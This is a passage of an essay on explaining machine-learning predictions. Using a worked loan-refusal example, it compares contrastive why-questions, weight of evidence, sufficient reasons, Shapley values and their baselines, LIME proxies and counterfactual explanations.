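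This last test fails for the red stickers on the clerks' folders, because they match the missed payments exactly and so each screens off the other. Van Fraassen concluded only that an answer is better in some respect if it screens off another and isn't screened off by it. He said he was less confident in his tests than in the rest of the theory, and he could say little about how to choose which background knowledge to set aside.

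### One case or two

Ana's questions about Ben and Cara compare decisions that the model really made. Miller calls these bi-factual questions. "Why did the model refuse me rather than approve me?" is what he calls a counterfactual question, because it compares a real decision with one that the model never made. He defines both kinds with structural causal models, which consist of variables and functions that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. A situation is a causal model together with the values it receives from outside. A counterfactual question concerns one situation, in which the fact and the foil cannot both be true. A bi-factual question compares the fact in one situation with a surrogate, Miller's term for something that happened in a second situation.

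An answer to either kind of question pairs part of a cause of the fact with the corresponding part of a cause of the foil or surrogate, and the two parts have nothing in common. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of small creatures by features such as their legs, eyes and wings. If asked why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", he would answer that a bee has a stinger and a fly doesn't, and that a bee has four wings and a fly has two. He would leave out the six legs because, although they are a cause of the label, flies also have six.

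| Question | Kind | Answer as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse Ana rather than approve her? | Counterfactual | A missed payment, against none; or an income of 32, against 40 |
| Why did it refuse Ana but approve Ben? | Bi-factual | A missed payment, against none |
| Why did it refuse Ana but approve Cara? | Bi-factual | An income of 32, against 41 |
| Why did it refuse an applicant with a missed payment and a sum of 36 in May but approve the same file in June? | Bi-factual, with two versions of the model | A deduction of ten points, against five |

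Several different changes to Ana's file would have got her the loan, so the counterfactual question has several possible answers, called counterfactual explanations, and someone has to choose among them. Comparing Ana's file with Ben's or Cara's removes the need to choose. The last row shows that the answer can also be a change in the function, when the bank retrains the model and the input stays the same.

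Dan's case exposes a weakness in Miller's basic definition. The definition uses minimal causes, which are sets of facts from which nothing can be dropped. Ana's lack of a guarantor is not part of any minimal cause of her refusal, because a high enough income alone would have changed the outcome and a guarantor alone would not. Under this definition, the explanation therefore includes only her income of 32 against Dan's 36, yet Ana would still have been refused with an income of 36 and no guarantor. Miller also offers a looser definition that does not require causes to be minimal, and under it the explanation includes both differences.

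Bi-factual questions can also ask why two outcomes are the same. For example, someone might ask why the model approved both Ben and Cara when only Cara has a missed payment. Van Fraassen's second presupposition rules out such questions, since both members of the contrast class are true. Charles Cross has argued that they should be allowed. His example is a therapy group whose leader asks each member, "Why did you, in contrast to the others, start drinking too much?"

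Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. He cites a 2019 study of diagnosis in intensive care, in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs whose diagnoses might have been different.

### Whether the contrast is needed

David-Hillel Ruben and Dennis Temple argued that contrast is an unnecessary complication. On their view, "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a longer statement. Ana would be asking why the model refused her and didn't refuse Ben.

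Lipton replied that explaining the longer statement requires too much. The bank would have to explain both decisions in full, citing Ana's missed payment and her sum of 32, and Ben's clean record and his sum of 32. Ana only wants to know what made the difference. A defender of the reduction could say that the difference is simply the part of the full explanation that she lacks, so the contrast affects how much the bank should say but doesn't change what it has to explain.

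Mark Risjord's objection is harder to answer in this way. If P rules out both Q and R, then "P and not Q" and "P and not R" are both logically equivalent to P. So if Ruben and Temple are right, "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P rather than R?" must be the same question. Risjord's counterexample is Art, who is a vegan and allergic to chocolate. His veganism explains why he ate fruit for dessert rather than ice cream, and his allergy explains why he ate fruit rather than chocolate.

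This problem arises constantly with a classifier that has many labels. Miller's program gives each picture a single label, so "bee and not fly" and "bee and not spider" are equivalent. Yet the number of legs helps to answer "Why a bee rather than a spider?", since bees have six and spiders have eight, but it doesn't help with the question about the fly, which also has six.

Temple could reply that equivalent statements don't always have the same explanation. Van Fraassen came close to this view. He held that a statement of an element's atomic structure can answer a question that a statement of its spectrum can't, even though accepted theory implies that the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. Because of this difference, he was inclined to treat them as different propositions. But anyone who gives this reply needs to be able to tell which of the equivalent statements the questioner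 means, and the simplest way is to name the foil.

The dispute makes little difference for the loan model. "The model refused Ana and not Ben" and "The model refused Ana and not Cara" are not equivalent, so the reduction still distinguishes the question about Ben from the question about Cara.

### What counts as a relevant answer

The best-known objection to van Fraassen, which Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made in 1987, is that he puts no limits on the relevance relation R. This "allows just about anything to count as the answer to just about any" why-question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the objection. If R can be any relation, "Because it was a Tuesday" is a direct answer to Ana's question, provided that this is true.

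Van Fraassen could say that this answer does badly on his second test, because the day does not favour refusal over approval. But other bad answers do well on that test. One is "Because the model would refuse her again tomorrow", which also met Bromberger's conditions. If the model is deterministic, this answer implies that it refused her today, so the answer gets the highest possible score. Only a restriction on R can exclude it.

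We can restrict R, much as we restricted Bromberger's conditions, to the model's inputs and what the function does with them. This answers the objection for questions about why the function gave a certain output, but it concedes a good deal to Kitcher and Salmon. The sticker is irrelevant because the program never reads it, whatever the speakers' interests, so something other than the context determines what counts as relevant.

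The restriction is also too narrow for questions about the model's training, such as why it takes off ten points for a missed payment. A bank would need a different relevance relation for each kind of question, and some way to find out which kind a customer is asking.

Even when R is settled, the choice of foil can be abused. A bank that would rather not discuss its records could compare Ana with Cara and truthfully tell Ana that her income was too low. Ana might never learn that she lost ten points for a missed payment, and if the record of that payment were wrong, she would not know to dispute it. It is safest to let the person asking the question choose the foil, and to ask them for one if they haven't given it. Methods that score each feature's contribution require a similar choice of baseline input to measure from.

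Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose asking the user for the relevance relation. Designers of explanation software would start from a specification of what the user counts as an explanation, which plays the part of R, rather than from a familiar type of simple model, such as a decision tree, as they tend to do now. The designer must then build an explainer that takes in the model and an input and produces an explanation of that kind, or show that this is impossible because the information isn't there or the computation would take too long. Naik and Turán simplify the contrast to "this output and not something else".

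Their main example comes from chemistry, where graph neural networks classify molecules represented as graphs of atoms joined by bonds. An existing method, GNNExplainer, looks for a small part of the graph that carries a lot of information about the network's output, so its relevance relation is "is a part of". A chemist might want something else. In one of Naik and Turán's experiments, the correct classification depends on a graph's radius, the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others. No small part of the graph can show this. They adapted GNNExplainer to return a tree that links every point to a central one, and illustrate the result on a graph with 10 points and a radius of 2.

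They recommend the approach for science, medicine and forensics, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like, but they admit that it leaves part of the problem to the user. It would not help Ana much, since she has no specification to give. The model also may not work in the terms the user prefers. For example, a chemist may ask for an explanation in terms of molecular parts when the network relies on something else. An honest explainer then has to report that it has no such explanation.

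### Weight of evidence

Van Fraassen declined to give a formula for how far an answer favours the topic, but he remarked that the statistician I. J. Good's work on weight of evidence deserved more attention from philosophers. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, turned Good's idea into a way of explaining classifiers, and they credit van Fraassen and Lipton with the view that people explain by contrast. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, set the method out more fully. The weight that a piece of evidence e gives to one hypothesis h against another, h′, is

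woe(h/h′ : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true. The weight is positive when the evidence favours h and negative when it favours h′.

Suppose the model refuses 200 applicants and approves 800. A missed payment appears in the records of 120 of the refused applicants (60%) and 120 of the approved ones (15%). It is therefore four times as common among the refused, and its weight in favour of refusal is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

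By Bayes' rule, the weight is what we add to the log odds of a hypothesis when we learn the evidence:

log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

Before we know anything about an applicant, the odds of refusal are 200 to 800, and their log is −1.39. Adding 1.39, the weight of a missed payment, gives 0, which means even odds. The model refused exactly half of the 240 applicants with a missed payment. An explanation of this kind reports the starting odds and the weight separately. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people who see only the final probability often neglect how common each outcome was beforehand.

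The weights of several features add up to their combined weight if we calculate each one given the features already counted. When there are many possible labels, the method rules them out in stages. A program that diagnoses diseases might first give the evidence for a viral disease against a bacterial one, then for one virus against the rest. In the 2019 paper, a simple classifier judged a breast tumour malignant although the starting odds, the radius and the area each slightly favoured benign. The explanation showed that the concavity and compactness of the cells had outweighed them.

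Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing users only the features with a large weight, for example above 2 or below −2. With natural logarithms, Ana's missed payment would not be shown. A more serious doubt is that the weight may not explain the decision at all. It measures how much more common a feature is among refused applicants, so it depends on who applied as well as on the formula. The red sticker has the same weight as the missed payment. We can exclude the sticker by counting only the model's inputs, but an input that the formula multiplies by zero could still get a large weight if it was correlated with low incomes. Weight of evidence describes how typical Ana's file is of the files that the model refuses, but we still need the formula, or experiments with it, to learn why the model refused hers.

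The 2019 paper lists the choice of contrast as an open problem. In interviews for the 2021 paper, ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool based on the method. Most managed to answer questions with it, though some struggled with the idea of starting odds.

### Which questions users ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020) investigated what users want to know about AI products. They began by reviewing existing explanation methods and listing the questions each could answer, which produced a question bank with nine categories. Six concern the model's reasoning: "How", "Why", "Why not", "What if", "How to be that" (what would have to change to get a different prediction) and "How to still be this" (what could change without affecting the prediction). The other three concern the model's training data, its output and its performance.

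They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. The designers first listed the questions that users of their product would ask, then went through cards showing the categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new types.

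These figures are limited evidence about users, because the designers reported users' questions from memory and no users took part. Some of the 170 questions came up after the designers had seen the cards, which may have made the questions more likely to fit them. "Why" and "Why not" also shared a card, so the interviews are a poor guide to how often people have a definite foil in mind.

Older evidence suggests that users often want to ask why a system didn't do something else. Miller's 2021 paper mentions that the medical program MYCIN let users ask "Why didn't you do X?" It also cites a 2009 study by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, which found that "Why not?" questions were important to users of software that adapts to its surroundings.

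The interviews are more informative about the kind of reason people want. A designer who worked on a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that users need the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. These users are asking about the shipment as well as the model, so a list of the inputs that influenced the prediction will help them only if those inputs are also causing the delay.

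## Explaining a prediction the model has made

Ana's question about her refusal has the general form "Why did the model give this output for this input?" Explanation software answers it in three main ways. It can pick out a few values in her file that guaranteed the refusal, give each feature a number for its contribution, or fit a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar applicants. Even for the loan model, these answers can differ on whether Ana's income mattered more than her missed payment, or mattered at all.

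### Sufficient reasons

Suppose that a model f received the input v. A set S of features, with the values they have in v, is a sufficient reason for the output f(v) if

1. every possible input x that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same output, so f(x) = f(v), and
2. no smaller set within S meets the first condition.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call this an abductive explanation in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They also prove that one can derive the answers to "why not?" from the answers to "why?", and vice versa.

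To find Ana's sufficient reason, we start with her whole file and try to free one feature at a time. We can leave out the guarantor, because the model refuses her with or without one. We have to keep the missed payment and the income, because a different value for either could get her the loan.

The model therefore refused Ana because she has an income of 32 and a missed payment. Together, these are her only sufficient reason, but other applicants can have more than one. An applicant with an income of 25, a missed payment and no guarantor has two sufficient reasons: the income with the missed payment, and the income with the lack of a guarantor. Cara's income of 41 is a sufficient reason for her approval by itself, since she can't score below 31 with that income.

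One drawback is that the definition uses exact values. The model would refuse anyone with a missed payment and an income below 35, with or without a guarantor, but Ana's sufficient reason includes only an income of 32. She can't tell from it whether an income of 33 would have been enough.

The search takes one check per feature, but each check covers every input that agrees with the values still in the set. For the loan model, that is at most 404 inputs. A model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion possible inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, put the practical limit for listing all the inputs at between 30 and 40 such features.

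For larger models, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logic and use an automated reasoner to check each feature. The reasoner searches for an input that keeps the fixed values but gets a different output. If it proves that none exists, the feature being tested can be left out of the explanation. The researchers say this works for any model that first-order logic can represent, including, with minor adaptations, every existing kind. However, the check can take far too long even when the model is easy to write in logic.

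Deciding whether a given feature belongs to any sufficient reason is even harder. Huang and Marques-Silva report that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, so it is probably harder than the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast method. Fast methods do exist for decision trees. Huang and Marques-Silva searched exhaustively through functions of three and four yes-or-no features, and studied particular functions with up to ten. An image classifier has far more features, so their results don't show that anyone can compute sufficient reasons for one. For a large network, people can instead use tools such as Anchors, which look for a sufficient set without analysing the model's internals. Ignatiev and colleagues call such methods heuristic because they offer no formal guarantee that the set is sufficient.

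### Shapley values and the baseline

Feature attribution gives each feature a number instead of selecting a few. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's software SHAP (2017) made them popular for explaining predictions. The features are the players, and the contribution of feature i is

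φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. In effect, we bring in the features one by one, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average this over every possible order.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four of these properties:

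- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the gap between the output and its starting value. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) has a version of this under the name "local accuracy".
- **Symmetry:** features that always make the same difference get the same contribution.
- **Uninformativeness:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their contributions.

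These properties lead to a single answer only after someone has chosen v, and v must specify an output even when some features are absent. The loan model can't run without an income. The simplest solution is to replace the missing values with those of a baseline applicant. The table lists explanations of Ana's score of 22 relative to five baselines, including the three applicants who got loans.

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Missed payment | No guarantor |
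|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, no missed payment, no guarantor | 45 | −13 | −10 | 0 |
| Income 36, no missed payment, no guarantor | 36 | −4 | −10 | 0 |
| Ben (32, no missed payment, no guarantor) | 32 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Cara (41, missed payment, no guarantor) | 31 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan (36, missed payment, guarantor) | 31 | −4 | 0 | −5 |

With a baseline income of 45, Ana's income counts for more than her missed payment. With a baseline of 36, the missed payment counts for more, although nothing about Ana or the model has changed. The baseline acts as an unstated foil. Each row answers the question "Why did Ana score 22 rather than what this applicant scored?", and the rows for Ben, Cara and Dan match the answers to her questions about them. A bank that sends Ana only the figures −13 and −10 has chosen for her which of these questions to answer.

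Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raised this difficulty by asking what a contribution is "compared to". For a count of words in a document, zero is a sensible baseline. But a lending model can only assess people with valid salaries, and it is unclear which salary to use as the baseline. With images, a grey baseline makes grey pixels seem to have no effect, while a blurred copy makes the classifier seem to use only fine texture and ignore colour. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about data in tables, which rarely have a neutral reference point. Choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

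A common alternative is to average over many possible values of the absent features. The interventional version draws these values from the whole population, regardless of the present features. The observational version draws them only from cases that match the present features, so it can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the red sticker on the clerks' folders were recorded as a field that the formula multiplies by zero. Suppose also that 240 of 1,000 applicants have a missed payment, and that missed payments are unrelated to the other features. The average deduction is then 2.4 points, so Ana's 10-point deduction puts her 7.6 points below average. The interventional version assigns all 7.6 points to the missed payment. The observational version assigns 3.8 to the missed payment and 3.8 to the sticker, because either one reveals the other.

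Averaging can also mislead in practice. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a language model that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. With randomly drawn baselines, the Shapley values correctly ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but usually gave "plot" and "but" misleading ranks.

The figures also depend on which output we explain. The table above explains Ana's score, but she asked about the decision, which we can code as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If we start from the applicant with an income of 45, lowering the income to 32 and adding a missed payment lead to a refusal only when combined, so each gets −½. If we start from an income of 36, the missed payment leads to a refusal whether or not we also lower the income to 32, so the missed payment gets −1 and the income gets 0, even though Ana's income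 is part of her sufficient reason.

### When the scores and the sufficient reasons disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that, at a minimum, an importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. Even exact Shapley values can violate both requirements.

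One of their examples is a function of three features, each 0 or 1. The output equals the second feature if the first is 1, and the third if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the sufficient reason consists of the first two values. The third is irrelevant because the function doesn't use it when the first is 1. Here v(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 0, 1) on the features in S. This average can include inputs where the first feature is 0 and the third does matter, so the third feature gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

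The same thing happens in Ana's case on a smaller scale. If we average her decision over all 404 possible inputs, her income gets about −0.391, her missed payment −0.275 and her lack of a guarantor −0.012. By Huang and Marques-Silva's standard the last figure should be zero, but at least the ranking is sensible.

They then checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because each function has 16 inputs and one misranking is enough for it to count. The researchers recorded 105,184 misrankings among about 1.05 million pairs of a function and an input, or roughly 10%. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model. The researchers' results for decision trees trained on six public datasets are more informative. In those trees,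 the share of inputs with a misranking ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%.

The SHAP software adds further errors because it approximates the exact values. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of 3,200 inputs from the same six datasets.

Later papers deal with some of the obvious replies. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking occurs for functions with any number of yes-or-no features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the examples to features with more than two values and models with more than two outputs. Someone could also defend the score of 1/8 because its sign correctly indicates that a third value of 1 tends to raise the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this kind of defence on the grounds that an irrelevant feature plays no part in producing or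 changing the prediction.

A better defence is that relevance in this sense applies to only one of the questions a person might ask. If we explain the decision with Dan as the baseline, Ana's income and her lack of a guarantor get −½ each, and her missed payment gets 0. These scores correctly answer "Why did the model refuse Ana and not Dan?", since Dan has a missed payment too. Judged by Ana's sufficient reason, though, they are as bad as possible, because an irrelevant feature has a large score and a relevant one has none. The defence therefore works only when somebody has asked about Dan. An average over every possible input doesn't correspond to any foil Ana would have in mind, so the objection still applies to a bank that presents such averages as the importance of each feature.

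The critics themselves propose a repair in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). They attribute the problem to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. In their example, a model with two features returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it returns −½ or 1½, depending on the second. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone is a sufficient reason for the output, but it gets a score of 0 and the second gets ¼. The first feature scores 0 because fixing it raises the average output by ¼ if it is fixed before the second feature and lowers it by ¼ if it is fixed after, and the two effects cancel.

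In the repaired version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Ana's income and missed payment get ½ each and the guarantor gets 0, and nobody has to choose a baseline. But she learns no more from these scores than from her sufficient reason, because when a prediction has only one sufficient reason, all the features in it tie. The repaired scores are also NP-hard to compute, even for some restricted kinds of logical circuit where the original scores can be computed quickly.

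Létoffé and colleagues offer a fix that needs less computation. They run SHAP on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the model's output. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP produced 4 to 15 misrankings per tree and their version produced none, though they concede that their version could still mislead on other models. In their 2026 overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still treat SHAP as a prime example of a method that lacks rigour, and they survey logic-based methods as the alternative.

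### LIME and the fidelity of a proxy

A proxy model imitates the original so that people can explain the imitation in its place. A local proxy only has to imitate it near one input. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. It chooses the proxy g that minimises

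L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here πₓ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original input x. The loss L measures how badly g imitates the model f on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by counting the features that g uses. When g is linear, L is usually a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Suppose we want a proxy for Ana's decision, coded again as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. We give equal weight to the 20 possible inputs with incomes from 30 to 34, give no weight to the rest, and let the proxy use only one feature. The best proxy is g = 1 − m, where m is 1 if there is a missed payment and 0 otherwise. Of the 20 inputs, the model refuses the ten with a missed payment and approves the ten without one, so the loss is zero.

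The proxy's explanation is that Ana was refused because she has a missed payment, and that her income had no effect. This is true of the proxy but false of the model, which would approve her with an income of 40. If Ana believes the explanation, she may not apply again after a pay rise.

We can catch this mistake by measuring fidelity, which is how often the proxy gives the same output as the model. The next table compares the one-feature proxy with one that also uses income.

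| Proxy | Incomes 30–34 | Incomes 22–42 | Incomes 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if there is a missed payment | 20 of 20 | 62 of 84 (74%) | 222 of 404 (55%) |
| Take income, subtract 10 for a missed payment, refuse below 30 | 20 of 20 | 74 of 84 (88%) | 394 of 404 (98%) |

Both proxies match the model perfectly close to Ana, so checking only there couldn't tell them apart. The two-feature proxy does worse on incomes from 22 to 42 than on the full range, because all ten of its errors concern applicants near the threshold who have guarantors. A proxy can therefore have high overall fidelity and still be wrong in the cases where applicants are most likely to dispute a decision. Anyone who reports a proxy's fidelity needs to say which inputs the figure covers.

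The explanation also depends on how much weight each combination of features gets. If each of d features can be on or off, there are 2ᵈ combinations, but a linear function has only d + 1 adjustable numbers and generally can't match the model's output on all of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe LIME as giving more weight to combinations near the original input, DeepLIFT as using only the nearest ones, and SHAP as averaging over the effects of switching each feature. They see no reason in advance to prefer any of these.

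### Kits and simple functions

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare proxies to the approximate models that scientists use. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. People given a local proxy often don't know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore describe proxies as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert who knows a proxy's limits can use it to answer "what if" questions or to find out what would have changed a decision, but a layperson given the proxy as the explanation may be misled.

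The one-feature proxy for Ana's refusal supports this argument. The bank's analyst can use it safely because he or she knows that it holds only for incomes from 30 to 34, but Ana can't. Stating the range along with the proxy would partly fix this, and they recommend doing so. They also favour giving people an alternative set of data that would have led to a different result. All three had already proposed a method for this, so they weren't neutral, but their criticism of proxies doesn't depend on whether their method works.

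In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) go further and conclude that current explanation algorithms answer only the question of how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. They consider seven questions that a user might ask after her spam filter labels an email as spam. They set aside the question of what distinguishes spam from normal email, because it is about the world and not the filter. They also set aside "Why did the filter label this email as spam?", because they think the answer lies in how the developers chose the training data and the type of model, and explanation algorithms work without that information. They are left with the question of how the filter tells spam from other email, which is a specific case of the question they think the algorithms answer.

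Renftle and colleagues are right that neither Shapley values nor LIME can explain why the model learned to take off ten points for a missed payment. But why the model refused Ana is a different question, and the formula and her file are enough to answer it. Renftle and colleagues themselves mention a reading of Alice's "why" question on which the answer could be a small edit to the email that would have changed its label. So their conclusion holds only if the "why" question is about the model's origins.

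Ana's sufficient reason is a good test of both arguments because it isn't an approximation. The model refuses every applicant with an income of 32 and a missed payment, so there is no fidelity to measure. It is also clear which inputs the reason covers, which removes Mittelstadt and colleagues' worry about people who don't know where a proxy fails. But it covers only two of the 404 possible inputs, Ana's file with and without a guarantor, so it is much less useful than the two-feature proxy for answering other questions.

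Renftle and colleagues could reply that a sufficient reason is still a simple function, which returns "refuse" for those two inputs and nothing for the others. They define proxies broadly enough to include feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. But a sufficient reason identifies what in this input guaranteed this output, so it answers the question they thought no algorithm could answer.

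Their objections are stronger for large networks. If an exact check takes too long and the engineer accepts a set of pixels that has only passed many trials, fidelity is again a concern. Even a proven sufficient reason may fail at what Renftle and colleagues call translation, which means expressing a model's technical attributes in terms that people understand. If nobody has a concept for the pixels that guarantee a label, everyone is in what Bromberger called a b-predicament.

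## Explaining predictions the model would make for other inputs

Once the model has refused her, Ana will probably want to know what would have got her the loan. The answer concerns predictions that the model hasn't made. Three questions are easy to run together at this point:

- Why did the model refuse Ana rather than approve her?
- What change to her file would get her approved?
- Why would the model still refuse her if she had a guarantor?

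The question "Why did the model refuse Ana rather than approve her?" is about an existing prediction and includes a foil, which is approval. The answer is a difference, such as a missed payment instead of none, or an income of 32 instead of 40.

The question "What change would get Ana approved?" calls for a search among potential predictions and isn't a why-question. The loan model approves 274 of its 404 possible inputs, and any of those 274 would have got her the loan. Most of them are no help to her. For example, she gains little from hearing that the model would have approved her with an income of 100. The search therefore needs some way of ranking the inputs.

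"Why would the model still refuse Ana if she had a guarantor?" is a why-question about a potential prediction, so it presupposes a conditional, that the model would refuse Ana if she had a guarantor. Bromberger's conditions apply as they did to the real refusal and give the answer "Because she would have a missed payment and a sum of 37." If Ana asked why the model would refuse her even with an income of 41, the bank should correct her, because the model would then approve her.

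Confusing these questions leads to bad answers. If Ana found a guarantor and earned 3 more, she would score 30 and get the loan, so this is a good answer to the question about what to change. But a guarantor alone would have made no difference, so the bank shouldn't give the lack of one as the reason for the refusal. The missed payment helps to explain the refusal, but Ana can't undo it, so mentioning it doesn't help her decide what to change.

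### Searching for the nearest approval

The best-known search method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. Their counterfactual explanations state which values led to the output and which other values would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same.

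Wachter and colleagues took this form from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt the idea: q explains someone's belief in p if they would stop believing p if q were false. Such an explanation describes the believer and may have little to do with reality. In their example, someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A model's output can depend on an input in the same way.

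To find a counterfactual for an input x, they look for a new input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the output we want, and d measures how far x′ is from x. Unlike training, this search holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input. λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching y′. In practice, one solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

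Suppose that we want Ana's score to reach 30 and consider only pay rises. If a rise of t thousand pounds costs t/10, we minimise

λ (8 − t)² + t/10

and the best rise is t = 8 − 1/(20λ). When λ is 0.01, this is only 3, because falling short of the target costs so little. When λ is 1, it is 7.95, and when λ is 100, it is 7.9995. As λ grows, the answer approaches the 8 that Ana needs.

With a complicated model, a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can be useful too, since they show different ways of getting the output.

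For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, we find the median value of the feature in the dataset, measure how far each person's value is from that median, and take the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person, and a few extreme values don't distort the scale. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, also favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to describe.

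The formula can divide by zero for yes-or-no features. If 240 of 1,000 applicants have a missed payment, the median is "no", and because most applicants are at the median, the median absolute deviation is zero. For Ana, we can count a change in a yes-or-no feature as a distance of 1 and compare two scales for income.

| Change to Ana's file | Cost if income is scaled by 10 | Cost if income is scaled by 5 |
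|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Remove the missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Add a guarantor and raise income by 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The smallest change that would get Ana approved is a pay rise on one scale and a clean record on the other, and the order switches when the scale is 8. If the bank sets its scale from the spread of incomes among its applicants, its advice to Ana depends partly on who else applied, even though the model's treatment of her file doesn't.

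The table counts any approval as a success, but the formula targets a score of exactly 30. Without the missed payment, Ana would score 32, so when income is scaled by 5, the formula's solution is to remove the missed payment and also cut her income by 2, for a total distance of 1.4. The model would approve that file, but no bank would want to send Ana a letter suggesting that she needed a lower income. The bank can avoid this by accepting any score of 30 or more.

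Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search mostly changed earlier grades, because these have a much narrower range than exam scores, and it gave one student an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the distance above, it did not change earlier grades. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

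The search at first treated race as a number and assigned it meaningless values such as −0.3. To prevent this, the researchers ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the result closer to the original input. Images are harder to keep realistic. A search for the smallest change that alters a photograph's label often finds one that people can barely see, because the new image lies slightly outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers had better ways to describe what real images are like.

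### Getting "why" from "why not"

We can also ask which features would have to change to alter the output, without asking by how much. Ignatiev and colleagues define a contrastive, or "why not", explanation as a minimal set of features whose values we could change to get a different output while keeping all the others fixed. "Minimal" means that no smaller subset would be enough.

Ana has two such explanations, {income} and {missed payment}. {Guarantor} isn't one, because adding a guarantor would still leave her three points short. {Income, guarantor} isn't one either, because changing her income alone is enough.

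Ignatiev and colleagues derive one kind of explanation from the other by using the fact that each sufficient reason is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every "why not" explanation, and each "why not" explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason. They derive this fact from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults, but a direct proof is short.

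A set of features is *sufficient* if holding their values fixed guarantees the output, and *reversing* if changing only their values can alter it. A set R is reversing exactly when the features outside R are not sufficient.

1. Suppose that S is sufficient but shares no feature with some reversing set R. Then all of S lies outside R. Fixing everything outside R would guarantee the output, since fixing extra features can't undo a guarantee. So R isn't reversing after all, which is a contradiction.
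2. Suppose instead that S is not sufficient. Then the features outside S form a reversing set, and S shares no feature with it.

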